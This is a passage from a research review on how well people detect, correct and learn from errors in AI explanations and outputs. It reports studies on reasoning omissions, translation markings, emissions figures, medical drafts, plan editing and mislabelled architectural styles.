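The wording of the question may have lowered the hit rate further. "Factual or logical error" describes a contradiction or a hallucination well, but a person could notice a missing step and still answer no. The researchers tried other wordings on an AI judge but not on people.

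| Instructions to the AI judge | Omissions caught | False alarms on clean chains | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general question that participants answered | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Definitions of the three types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| An added instruction to look for missing premises | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

The definitions made the judge much better at recognising omissions. The added instruction raised the hit rate again but also led to more false alarms. If people respond the same way, telling reviewers what counts as an omission would help more than telling them to look for one.

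A fixed list of required parts might also help reviewers notice omissions. A moderator who knows the parts of the hate speech rule on dehumanisation can check each one for a missing tag. A dropped tag may therefore be easier to notice than a dropped step in free text, but Park and colleagues tested only free text.

How much this matters depends on how often real systems leave things out. Park and colleagues collected explanations of 200 situations from six AI models and had GPT-5.2 sort the errors by type. Omissions were the most common type, at roughly 56 to 68 percent. They describe these figures as shares of all explanations, but they also report that only 23 percent of GPT-5.2's explanations had any error, so the figures are probably shares of the errors. Omissions were also the most common natural errors in the DALPHI study of text annotation and in the ToolHACE dataset.

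The count for the reasoning chains is uncertain because the judge, using the definitions of the three types, wrongly found errors in 20 percent of clean chains. It flagged only slightly more of GPT-5.2's chains, 23 percent, so a large part of that model's apparent errors could be false alarms. Two people reviewed a sample of the labels and reached 92 percent agreement, which is somewhat reassuring. The models date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may leave out more or less.

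### Noticing an error without finding it

Participants in that experiment only had to say whether there was an error. Lim and colleagues also asked which step contained it, and compared six ways of presenting the reasoning. Their 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, worked on school arithmetic, logic puzzles or questions that require several facts. For the error task, each person saw GPT-5's reasoning for one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions had no errors, and the others contained one wrong calculation or one false premise. The researchers planted no omissions.

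The table gives the counts behind the published percentages. A participant who answered "I cannot determine" counted as having noticed an error, but the figures for locating it include only those who picked a step. The last column shows how many people found each format the most helpful overall, and five people saw no difference.

| Format | Errors noticed | False alarms | Right step located | Votes |
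|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
| Several solutions with a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| A plan, then its steps | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| A series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
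| A general template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

Across all formats, participants noticed 163 of 173 errors (94 percent) but identified the step containing the error for only 109 (63 percent). They would have seemed much better at checking if they had only been asked whether there was an error.

The 94 percent rate is also far above the rates for moral judgments, probably because the task was easier. An arithmetic problem has a definite answer. Participants could also spot an error by noticing that one version of a solution disagreed with the others, whereas a reviewer at work usually sees only one rationale.

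Lim and colleagues emphasise that people preferred elaborate formats but checked plain steps best. Both findings are based on small numbers. Most of the false-alarm rates come from about 25 judgments each, so one different judgment would have changed a rate by four percentage points. Plain steps had two false alarms and the series of smaller problems had five, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in four. The most popular format beat plain steps by only 13 votes to 11.

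The differences in locating errors are harder to dismiss. Participants found the right step in 21 of 22 cases with plain steps and in 12 of 23 with a template, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But each format had only six or nine faulty versions, so one or two errors that could plausibly belong to either of two steps would have lowered its score considerably. The template and the series of smaller problems were also the only formats that included errors in factual questions.

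People's opinions of the formats partly matched how well they performed with them. Sixteen people chose plain steps as the format that made errors easiest to detect, more than chose any other. The series of smaller problems was the favourite for finding where the reasoning went wrong, and people located 19 of 21 errors with it. The plan followed by steps is the better example of a mismatch, because it got the most votes overall but the second-lowest score for locating errors.

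### When a warning is wrong

Highlights can also warn readers which sentences in an AI's answer may be false. If the warnings are wrong, they may draw attention to true sentences and away from false ones. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues tested this in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) with 12 people who answered questions about a fictional company.

For each of 80 items, participants read an AI's answer and had five minutes to complete three multiple-choice questions. They could check the answer against the company's documents. The researchers had planted false or unsupported statements in many of the answers, and GPT-5 tried to detect them. Participants got 78.1 percent of the questions right with no highlights and 87.5 percent when one colour marked sentences that contradicted the documents and another marked unsupported ones.

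Everyone then did 20 more items with the two-colour highlights, and the researchers deliberately flipped the labels on ten of them. Accuracy was 78.6 percent on the flipped items and 90.0 percent on the others (p = 0.04). Each figure comes from 360 answers, but these cover only 12 people and ten items. The flipped and unflipped items were different, so some of the gap may be because the flipped items had harder questions. Participants always did this part last, when they were practised but perhaps tired.

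Participants did about as well with flipped labels as with no highlights. They may have lost the benefit of the warnings without being misled further, though this comparison is again between different items.

The quiz had no question about whether any labels were wrong, so it offers only indirect evidence of whether readers noticed errors. A reader who suspected a label would probably have opened the documents or taken longer. Kamei and colleagues found no clear sign of either on the flipped items, but with 120 attempts on each side of the comparison, they could have missed a modest effect.

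In the main experiment, all participants also tried a version that added a short explanation of each warning. They generally ranked this version the most useful, although their accuracy was no higher, at 86.9 percent. They opened the documents about nine times per 20 items with explanations and about 12 times without them. The statistical evidence for this drop is weak (p = 0.06), but several participants said the explanations saved them effort.

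### The cost of checking

Saving effort may explain many missed errors. Checking takes time and attention, and it is worthwhile only if

chance of an error × chance that checking will find it × value of finding it > cost of checking.

Reviewers have less reason to look for omissions than for other errors, because omissions take more work to find and the search is less likely to succeed. Finding one may also be worth little to the reviewer. A crowdworker paid $12 an hour gives up ten cents' worth of time by spending another 30 seconds on a chain, and may gain nothing by finding the error.

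*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this idea. In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In some groups, it also highlighted its path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

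The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, which were tedious to solve alone, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When the researchers gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), people had to trace it themselves and accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path. The written directions seemed no better than no explanation.

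In the largest mazes, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. They were willing to give up more of their reward for an explanation when the maze was harder or the explanation was easy to follow.

Fok and Weld (2023) proposed in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compared this to problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, it can take a very long time to colour a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection.

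Few rationales let the reader verify the AI's answer directly. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that says so, the reader can check the answer at once. But suppose it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise at the start. The highlighted words are in the review, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can discover this only by reading the part that the AI did not highlight. Fok and Weld use the example to show that highlights suit some tasks and not others. It also shows why omissions take so much work to check, because the reader has to go back to the whole text, which the highlights were supposed to make unnecessary.

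They also compared 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of them, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores had been enough to produce the gain without explanations. The difference is large, but they classified the explanations themselves, after the studies' results were known.

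### Objections to the cost explanation

The maze studies measured whether people accepted a wrong answer, not whether they noticed a wrong rationale. The path was bad exactly when the exit was wrong, so participants never saw a correct answer with a faulty explanation, a case where people have less to gain from checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that their mazes were low-stakes, enjoyable to some participants, and free of the imperfect explanations that real systems give.

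Reducing the effort needed to find an error also makes the error more noticeable. In one small exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong suggestion. Checking may have become easy enough to be worth the effort, or the error may simply have been impossible to overlook. The effect of the bonus is better evidence that people choose how hard to check, because the bonus changed what they could gain without changing the mazes.

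The effort of checking is also a less convincing explanation for missed errors when researchers ask about them directly. Park and colleagues gave each person only one chain, asked whether it contained an error, and excluded anyone who finished in under a minute. The median participant took 6.8 minutes. Some may still have skimmed, but others could have read every step, filled the gap from their own knowledge and seen nothing wrong, in which case more effort would not necessarily have helped.

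Not checking can also be sensible. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. Following the AI is the better policy, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Likewise, a moderator who can see that a post breaks the rules may have no reason to inspect the tags if only the verdict counts. An error missed for that reason has more to do with what the job requires than with the moderator's ability.

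Researchers could test how much of the problem is effort by paying a random half of reviewers a bonus for each omission they find and deducting money for each false alarm. If d′ rose, at least some reviewers could have found more of the missing steps by trying harder. If it stayed near 0.75, clearer instructions or a list of required steps would be more promising than better pay.

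## Do reviewers correct the errors?

Reviewers who can edit an AI's output correct many but not all of its errors, and they sometimes make correct parts wrong. Few studies have let people edit a rationale, so most of the evidence comes from people who corrected an AI's labels, answers or drafts.

An error can survive review for different reasons. Suppose "the council" is wrongly tagged as a target in the invented post "Somalis are rats, and the council keeps giving them flats". One moderator may not notice the error. Another may notice it but leave it, because the verdict is right and the queue is long. A third may try to correct it by moving the tag to "flats", which is also wrong. Moderators who overlook errors need help finding them, those who ignore errors need a reason to fix them, and those who fix them badly need clearer rules.

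### False markings in translations

Riley and colleagues showed professional translators false markings, which are the closest match to wrong tags. Each marking labels some words of a translation with an error type and severity, so a reader can check it against the text. But the markings were the translators' main product rather than reasons for a verdict, so the translators had more cause to fix them than a moderator who only has to rule on a post.

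Riley and colleagues chose one news document for each of two language pairs. Each document existed in 13 or 16 translations, nearly all by machines. They picked one or two words or word fragments at random in every segment of every translation, avoiding anything that three earlier translators had marked, and labelled the selection a major error of a random type. To make these false markings less conspicuous, they mixed them with the markings of the translator who had found the most errors in the document.

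The table shows what translators did with the planted markings and, in other documents, with markings made by a colleague or by themselves. Nobody told the translators where the markings came from.

| Markings under review | Deleted | Changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Chinese–English | 82.3% | 4.9% | 12.8% |
| Planted, English–German | 70.8% | 4.4% | 24.8% |
| A colleague's, Chinese–English | 25.3% | 12.8% | 61.9% |
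| A colleague's, English–German | 20.9% | 11.7% | 67.3% |
| Their own, Chinese–English | 10.9% | 7.8% | 81.3% |
| Their own, English–German | 10.2% | 6.4% | 83.4% |

The translators deleted planted markings more than three times as often as a colleague's markings, so they were not deleting at random. But Riley and colleagues had expected them to delete almost all the planted ones. The planted markings were crude errors, with random labels on random words, and translators might keep plausible errors more often.

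A few of the planted markings may have been right by accident, because a random marking could have landed on a real error that all three earlier translators had missed. Translators who reviewed a colleague's work added more than one new marking for every two they were given, which suggests that a first reviewer misses many errors. The researchers labeled every planted error "major" to make such accidental matches less likely.

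The translator who kept 78.8 percent of the planted markings also raised the English–German average considerably. If all ten translators in that group reviewed the planted document, the other nine kept about 19 percent on average. The overall average therefore doesn't describe what happens when a company sends each document to a single reviewer. Most documents would come back nearly clean, but those sent to this translator would keep about four in five of the false markings.

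Each language pair had only one document, so it is also unclear why the English–German translators kept more. They may have been less careful, or their text may have been harder to judge. Having 13 translations of the same sentences does not show which explanation is right.

Riley and colleagues planted no omissions, but their translators also reviewed markings by AI systems that had found far fewer errors than people do. The translators ended up with about 2.5 times as many markings as the AI in Chinese–English and 2.8 times as many in English–German. Translators working from scratch had marked about 2.7 times as many errors as the AI, so the AI's short list does not seem to have made reviewers stop early. This is more encouraging than the results for missing reasoning steps. Translators have to read the whole text for errors anyway, whereas someone reading an argument may have no reason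 to look for what is missing.

### Checking figures from company reports

Beck and colleagues planted errors in the AI's answers, which came without a rationale. Each answer was a figure for a company's greenhouse gas emissions in one year and category. Participants could compare the figure with the company's table, much as a moderator can compare a tag with a post.

Each of the 2,784 participants checked ten figures. The researchers had written the figures by hand, imitating mistakes that language models had made on the same task. They randomly varied three things, which produced eight groups. Some participants had to enter the right figure after rejecting one. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers also told half the participants that the most accurate tenth would earn a £0.75 bonus. Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four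 of those were wrong for everyone.

| Planted error | Share of participants who rejected it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules of the task | 31% |

Participants could find the first two kinds of error by looking up the right cell. To find the last kind, they had to understand rules about which emissions count, although every screen included a summary of the rules. By analogy, a moderator may find it easier to catch a tag on the wrong words than a tag that misapplies the policy to the right words. But the scored part had only four wrong figures, so each rate depends on very few tables.

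Lack of knowledge also led people to reject correct answers. Only 21 percent of participants accepted a correct figure from a BlackBerry report, because judging it required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

Having to enter a replacement made participants reject fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68 percent, against 66 percent without the requirement, though the difference disappeared in a model that controlled for participants' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have changed the criterion (how readily participants rejected a figure) but not the sensitivity (how well they told wrong figures from correct ones). The BlackBerry figure may have helped accuracy, since most people wrongly rejected it and becoming more accepting would have raised their score on it.

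Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Sceptics also had an advantage because four of the seven figures were wrong. A person who rejected every figure would have scored 57 percent, and one who accepted every figure would have scored 43 percent. Sceptics might lose this advantage with an AI that rarely made mistakes.

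Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a clear difference. The bonus result seems to conflict with the maze studies, in which people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when correct answers paid more. But the maze studies paid a bonus for every correct answer, while here only one person in ten would get one. A bonus also can't make up for not knowing the accounting rules.

Participants rejected most of the digit slips, but they spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones. A reviewer can evidently catch an error without slowing down, so unchanged reading times would not prove that the Snapchat moderators had missed the wrong tags.

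### Moving a misplaced explanation

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (AAAI 2026), Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues had people edit what the researchers regarded as an explanation. They were studying explanatory interactive learning, in which people correct a model's explanations and developers use the corrections to retrain it. Earlier work had suggested that the order in which people see good and bad output affects their trust and the quality of their corrections.

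In the first of two experiments, 359 people saw 40 heavily blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed where an AI had detected it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or click where it should go, but could not resize it. The box fitted the face exactly in 24 photographs, overlapped it by a quarter in eight, and missed it completely in eight.

The researchers measured how much each final box overlapped the face, not the share of errors caught. Participants' edits raised the average overlap from 12.5 to 69 percent for misplaced boxes, but lowered it from 100 to 80 percent for correct ones. Because there were more correct boxes than misplaced ones, this damage cancelled about half of the improvement. Across all 40 photographs, the average overlap rose only from 65 to about 76 percent.

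Whether such editing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. A misplaced box gained 56.5 percentage points on average and a correct one lost 20, so the gains and losses balance when

share misplaced × 56.5 = share correct × 20,

which happens when about 26 percent of the boxes are misplaced. If people had behaved in the same way with a better AI, their edits would have made its boxes worse overall. They might have trusted a better AI more, though, and the instructions had told them to move any box that could be even slightly improved.

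Pesenti and colleagues also measured how much each final box overlapped the AI's original one, which helps separate errors that participants left alone from errors they repaired badly. An unmoved box overlaps its original position by 100 percent. The average overlap for the misplaced boxes was 18 percent, so participants left at most 18 percent of them in place. Even if they left that many, the boxes they moved covered only about 81 percent of the face, so some of the remaining error must have come from the repairs. Many of these repairs were probably near misses, since a box that is off by a tenth of its width and a tenth of its height still covers 81 percent of its target.

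To test whether the order of errors matters, the researchers showed everyone the same photographs, but the AI's accuracy rose from 40 to 80 percent, stayed at 60 percent, or fell from 80 to 40 percent, depending on the group. Overall accuracy was almost identical in the three groups. They differed most clearly on misplaced boxes in difficult photographs. People who had seen most of the errors early ended with boxes that overlapped the AI's by 19 percent, compared with 24 percent in the other groups, so they relied on the AI slightly less when they were unsure.

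In the second experiment, 354 people worked through two sessions and believed that the AI had been updated in between. The AI's accuracy in the first session did not affect how much they agreed with it in the second and barely affected the quality of their corrections. Trust ratings did not depend on order in either experiment. Like the results for the first three emissions figures, this suggests that a few early errors do little to change how people correct later ones.

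These findings apply less directly to rationales than the researchers' terms suggest. The extended version of the paper, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), includes the participants' instructions, which describe the AI's task as locating a face by placing a box around it. Participants therefore saw the box as the AI's answer, and never had to decide whether to bother correcting a faulty reason for a correct answer.

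### Errors in drafts

A written rationale has no separate tags to delete, so correcting it is more like editing a draft. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients in a simulated exercise. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors:

- a misspelt medication name
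- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach virus for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. An edit therefore does not prove that somebody has checked the content. Even so, 18 of the 20 said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 thought the drafts were safe to use.

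The results don't show why each error went uncorrected. A physician might have seen the misspelt name and considered it harmless. It is much less likely that many of the 15 who did not flag the ketoacidosis had recognised it and still sent advice about a stomach virus. That draft also resembled an omission, since it sounded reasonable but did not mention the real danger.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra et al., 2024) reports a more reassuring result from a small pilot. One radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest scans, starting from either a simulated AI draft or the usual template. Half of the drafts contained one to three planted errors. The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the drafts. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report when readers started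 from a draft and 0.38 when they started from the template, a difference that could easily be chance.

Those averages amount to about eight significant errors in 30 reports. If the faulty drafts were spread evenly, about 15 of the 30 reports began with at least one planted error, so the readers probably removed many of the planted errors. But some planted errors may have been too minor to count as significant, and the readers may have introduced some of the errors in the finished reports themselves. Acosta and colleagues did not report how many planted errors the readers corrected.

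The radiology readers' habits could also have helped them. The usual template describes a normal scan, so radiologists routinely have to add any abnormal findings. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI draft, whether true or false. This may have helped readers check invented findings, but it could not highlight missing ones.

### Repairs that go wrong

Someone who rejects a false statement still has to write something better. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 IBM employees who wrote sample answers for training a human resources chatbot. For each of eight questions, a participant saw a company document and an AI's draft answer. Four drafts were accurate, and four made claims that the document did not support. These were natural errors that the researchers had picked from a model's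 own output.

Participants used some of the AI's text in 92 percent of their answers when the draft was accurate and in 13 percent when it was inaccurate, so they usually rejected inaccurate drafts. But the quality of their answers, scored with six yes-or-no questions, was still lower with inaccurate drafts (4.34 points out of six, compared with 5.77 for accurate ones).

The false text they kept can't account for the whole drop. Even if every answer that used it had scored zero and all the others had scored 5.77, the average would have been about 5.0. The rest of the drop must have come from answers people wrote without the AI's text. Some of those answers were probably poor replacements. But the accurate and false drafts belonged to different questions, so the questions with false drafts may also have been harder.

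When participants did use false text, they sometimes kept it and added the right answer. One draft wrongly said that employees could use their corporate credit card for a hotel on a personal trip. A participant kept that sentence and then explained that employees should pay with their own card, so the finished answer contradicted itself. A reviewer correcting tags would make the same mistake by adding the target label to "Somalis" but leaving the false one on "the council".

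Clicks on the copy button were a poor measure of whether participants had used the AI's text. In 45 of the 142 answers that used the text, the participant had not pressed the button. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the AI's draft and submitted a reworded version of its false claim without pressing the button.

Each participant also got one of three measures meant to make people think harder. About a third had to write an answer before seeing the AI's, about a third had to read the document first, and the rest saw passages of the document that resembled the draft. None of the measures significantly reduced the harm from false drafts, but with only about 11 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

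People can also spoil correct work by editing it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI agent wrote step-by-step plans for everyday tasks and then carried them out. The steps were instructions rather than reasons, but as in a chain of reasoning, one bad step can ruin the result. Of the 248 participants, 121 could edit the plans. Three of the six plans were correct, and three had flaws that arose naturally.

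| Plan | Quality before editing (1–5) | Average after editing, in the two editing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange, flawed | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Credit card payment, flawed | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| TV repair, flawed | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Alarm, correct | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Flights, correct | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Trip to Japan, correct | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Only the currency plan improved. The original plan put two transactions in one step, and the agent performed only one action per step, so it always skipped one. A tutorial had explained this one-action rule, and the interface had a button for splitting a step. Even so, the agent completed both transactions for only 10 to 13 percent of the people who could edit the plan.

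Most participants probably did not notice the flaws. Among those who could not edit the plans, only 3 to 21 percent said they distrusted the flawed ones, depending on the plan and the group. Of the 121 participants with editing tools, 104 changed at least one plan, but they often changed the wrong thing.

### Seeing an error and leaving it

The best evidence that people knowingly leave errors alone is indirect. Beck and colleagues randomly assigned the extra work of typing a replacement, so that work must have caused the additional undercorrection. Some participants may have suspected that a figure was wrong and let it pass, while others may have looked less closely because they knew that finding an error would mean more work. Nobody asked them what they had noticed, so the data do not distinguish between these explanations.

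Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people should judge the AI's output and another should repair whatever the first group rejects. The judges would then have no reason to overlook an error. But in the experiment, people who did not have to type a replacement rejected more of the correct figures, so the repairers might have to deal with those as well.

*EduPanel* (2026) recorded whether reviewers noticed errors separately from whether they changed their ratings. Experts reviewed the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos, and some of that output contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 51 percent of the errors in which the AI reported something that was not there and 40 percent of those in which it missed something that was there.

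The experts could also revise their own ratings, and they changed 21 percent of them after wrong AI outputs and 17 percent after correct ones. An expert who rejects a wrong output has no reason to change a rating that was already right, so these figures do not show that experts noticed errors and left them. To show that, researchers would have to record that a reviewer recognised a fault in the AI's output, had the chance to repair it, and did not.

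### Telling the failures apart

Most of these experiments score only part of the process. The table shows where the errors were and what the researchers could learn from their main measures.

| Study | What contained the errors | What the scores reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Labels on words | Whether people removed, changed or kept each false label |
| Beck and colleagues | An answer | Whether people rejected it, but not whether their replacement was right |
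| Pesenti and colleagues | A box meant as an explanation | How far people moved from the AI's box and how close they came to the right place |
| Medical Economics on Biro's experiment | A draft | Whether the error survived and whether people had edited anything |
| Acosta and colleagues | A draft | How many significant errors remained, whatever their origin |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | A draft | Whether people used the AI's text and how good the final answer was |
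| *Plan-Then-Execute* | A plan | How good the final plan was and whether people trusted it |

None of them can reliably identify a reviewer who saw an error and chose to leave it. A translator who kept a label, for example, may not have looked at it, may have agreed with it, or may have thought it too trivial to remove.

It helps to ask people what is wrong before they repair it. After participants picked the faulty step, Lim and colleagues had them choose the type of error from five options, three of which were never the right answer. Someone who picks the faulty step but calls it irrelevant has located the error without understanding it. If participants had then edited the step, the researchers could have compared each repair with the person's diagnosis.

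*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that scored judging and repairing separately. Participants checked an AI's solutions to math word problems and wrote feedback on any mistakes, and the AI then tried again. The first score was the share of solutions that participants correctly judged right or wrong. The second was the share of wrong solutions that the AI corrected after their feedback. A low second score can mean that people spotted errors but could not explain them. But the AI might also fail to use good feedback, or solve the problem after a vague hint, so the second score depends on the AI as well as the person.

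With tags, researchers could separate the failures by randomly assigning reviewers to three groups. The first would edit the rationales freely. The second would also see a pointer to one suspicious tag in each rationale. The third would see the pointer and have to either change the tag or explain why it is right before moving on. Suppose these groups corrected 50, 80 and 90 percent of the planted errors. The difference between the first two groups would suggest that reviewers fail to find about 30 percent of the errors by themselves, and the difference between the last two that they leave another 10 percent alone when nobody requires them to act. Reviewers in the third group would have repaired the remaining 10 percent wrongly or mistaken them for correct tags, and researchers could tell which from their edits and explanations.

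The pointers would also have to mark correct tags on clean items. Otherwise reviewers could learn to delete whatever the software marked, and their corrections would be weak evidence of whether they had understood the error.

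## What does a wrong explanation do to decisions and learning?

A wrong explanation can make people reject a correct AI answer or learn something false alongside it, and a convincing explanation can make them accept a wrong answer. To measure either effect, researchers have to hold the answer fixed and change only the explanation, because if both are wrong and people do worse, the wrong answer alone may be the cause.

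### Right answers with wrong reasons

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), the full version of the bird study by Morrison and colleagues, used a short quiz to divide 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Each person identified twelve birds, three for each of the four ways to pair a right or wrong AI answer with a right or wrong explanation.

About half the participants saw written descriptions, and the others saw the three training pictures the model had rated most similar to the bird in question. The researchers counted a set of pictures as wrong if at least two of them showed a species other than the one the AI named. For one correctly identified Nashville Warbler, the pictures showed a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart.

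Mismatched pictures made people less likely to accept a correct answer from the AI. When non-experts had first misidentified a bird and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 26 percentage points less often if the pictures did not match that answer (p = 0.01). Experts switched 16 points less often, but the evidence for that drop is weak (p = 0.10). Wrong written descriptions made almost no difference for non-experts (3 points). Anyone can see that three pictures show different birds, but only someone who knows the Cerulean Warbler will notice that a description wrongly gives it a grey head. The picture errors may have done more harm because they were easier to see and so gave people a reason to doubt a correct answer.

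Non-experts' final accuracy was about 49 percent with correct explanations, whether text or pictures. With wrong explanations, it was 43 percent for text and 37 percent for pictures. These figures average over right and wrong AI answers, so always copying the AI would have scored 50 percent. Non-experts could do little but copy, since the reported gains imply that they had correctly named only 6 to 8 percent of the birds on their own. Experts had correctly named a little under half on their own and reached 55 to 57 percent with the AI. They did better than the AI alone even when its explanations were wrong.

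The AI's answer was right in every case used to compare how often people switched, so the comparison separates the effect of wrong explanations from that of wrong answers. But the model produced the wrong explanations itself, and it may have done so more often on harder pictures, so the difficulty of the pictures could account for part of the difference.

Spitzer and colleagues avoided that problem by showing every group pictures from the same pool. Their 160 participants sorted buildings into Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 40, which worked without AI, with the AI's answer alone, with its answer and a correct explanation, or with its answer and a wrong explanation. The AI's answers were always right. For the wrong explanations, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to give reasons that did not fit its answer, such as attributing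 Art Deco features to an Art Nouveau building.

Participants classified twelve buildings in these conditions and then six more without help. Afterwards they described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Group | Accuracy on the first 12 buildings | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
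| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The AI was always right, so people who saw its answers could go wrong only by rejecting them. People given wrong explanations rejected the answer in 67 of 480 cases, compared with 36 of 480 for people given correct explanations (p = 0.021). A person who overrules a right answer has relied on the AI too little, though Spitzer and colleagues interpret these rejections as over-reliance.

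Some of the rejections may have come from careful checking, since participants could open a correct description of each style at any time. Someone who looked up Art Nouveau and found that the AI's reasons described a different style had grounds to doubt the label.

The design isolates the explanation, but the accuracy gap between correct and wrong explanations may arise because correct ones help, wrong ones hurt, or both. Comparison with the group that saw only answers suggests that the benefit of correct explanations was larger than the harm of wrong ones. Correct explanations raised accuracy by 4.6 points over the answer alone, while wrong ones lowered it by 1.9 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.293).

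### What people learn from a wrong reason

People can apply an AI's explanation to later cases, as the student who failed the art history exam did, while its answer covers only the current case. Suppose the AI had correctly labelled a building Art Deco but explained that the style is known for flowing, plant-like curves, which are typical of Art Nouveau. If the student had copied the label, the mistake would not have shown until they had to judge a curved façade without the AI.

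People do learn from AI explanations. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird-identification system praised some explanations for helping them learn to identify birds. A new moderator could learn a content policy from an AI filter's tags in the same way. If the filter keeps tagging professions as protected characteristics in posts that break the rules for some other reason, those verdicts will all be right, but the moderator will learn a rule that isn't in the policy.

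Spitzer and colleagues argue that their participants suffered a misinformation effect, the psychologists' term for false information distorting a person's memory of an event. Working alone, people who had seen wrong explanations classified 63.3 percent of buildings correctly, compared with 72.5 percent for those who had seen correct ones. The difference is about half a building per person on a six-building test, and it is significant only by the lenient standard the researchers chose (p = 0.085).

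Most of this gap, too, is between correct explanations and no explanations. People who had seen wrong explanations did only 2.1 points worse than people who had seen answers alone (p = 0.356). They also did 12 points better than people who had worked without AI, probably because they learned something from the twelve correctly labelled buildings despite the false reasons. When the researchers measured improvement from an initial test, the group that had seen wrong explanations did not differ significantly from the group that had seen correct ones or the group that had seen answers alone (p = 0.97 for both).

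The written descriptions are better evidence of harm. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). If the wrong explanations had merely taught nothing, the two groups should have scored about the same. But the wrong-explanation group also reported more mental effort than the group with correct explanations, so some participants may have been confused by explanations that did not fit the pictures, rather than learning a false rule from them.

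The experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and participants assigned to wrong explanations saw only wrong ones. Longer exposure to wrong explanations could do more damage, but a mixture of correct and wrong ones might do less, since the correct ones would contradict the false rules.

### Gradual harm or a threshold?

An explanation can also be partly right. Baer and colleagues measured how much people learned about a simulated AI from highlights that were correct to different degrees. Participants saw curves 200 points long, which the AI sorted into two classes based on a peak or valley 30 points wide. The curves also had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the highlight to know where to look.

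The researchers made a highlight less correct by sliding it left or right at random, so participants could not learn to allow for the shift. Participants predicted the AI's choice for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 without. Guessing would have scored 50 percent on the second set.

| Overlap with the decisive part | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
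| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

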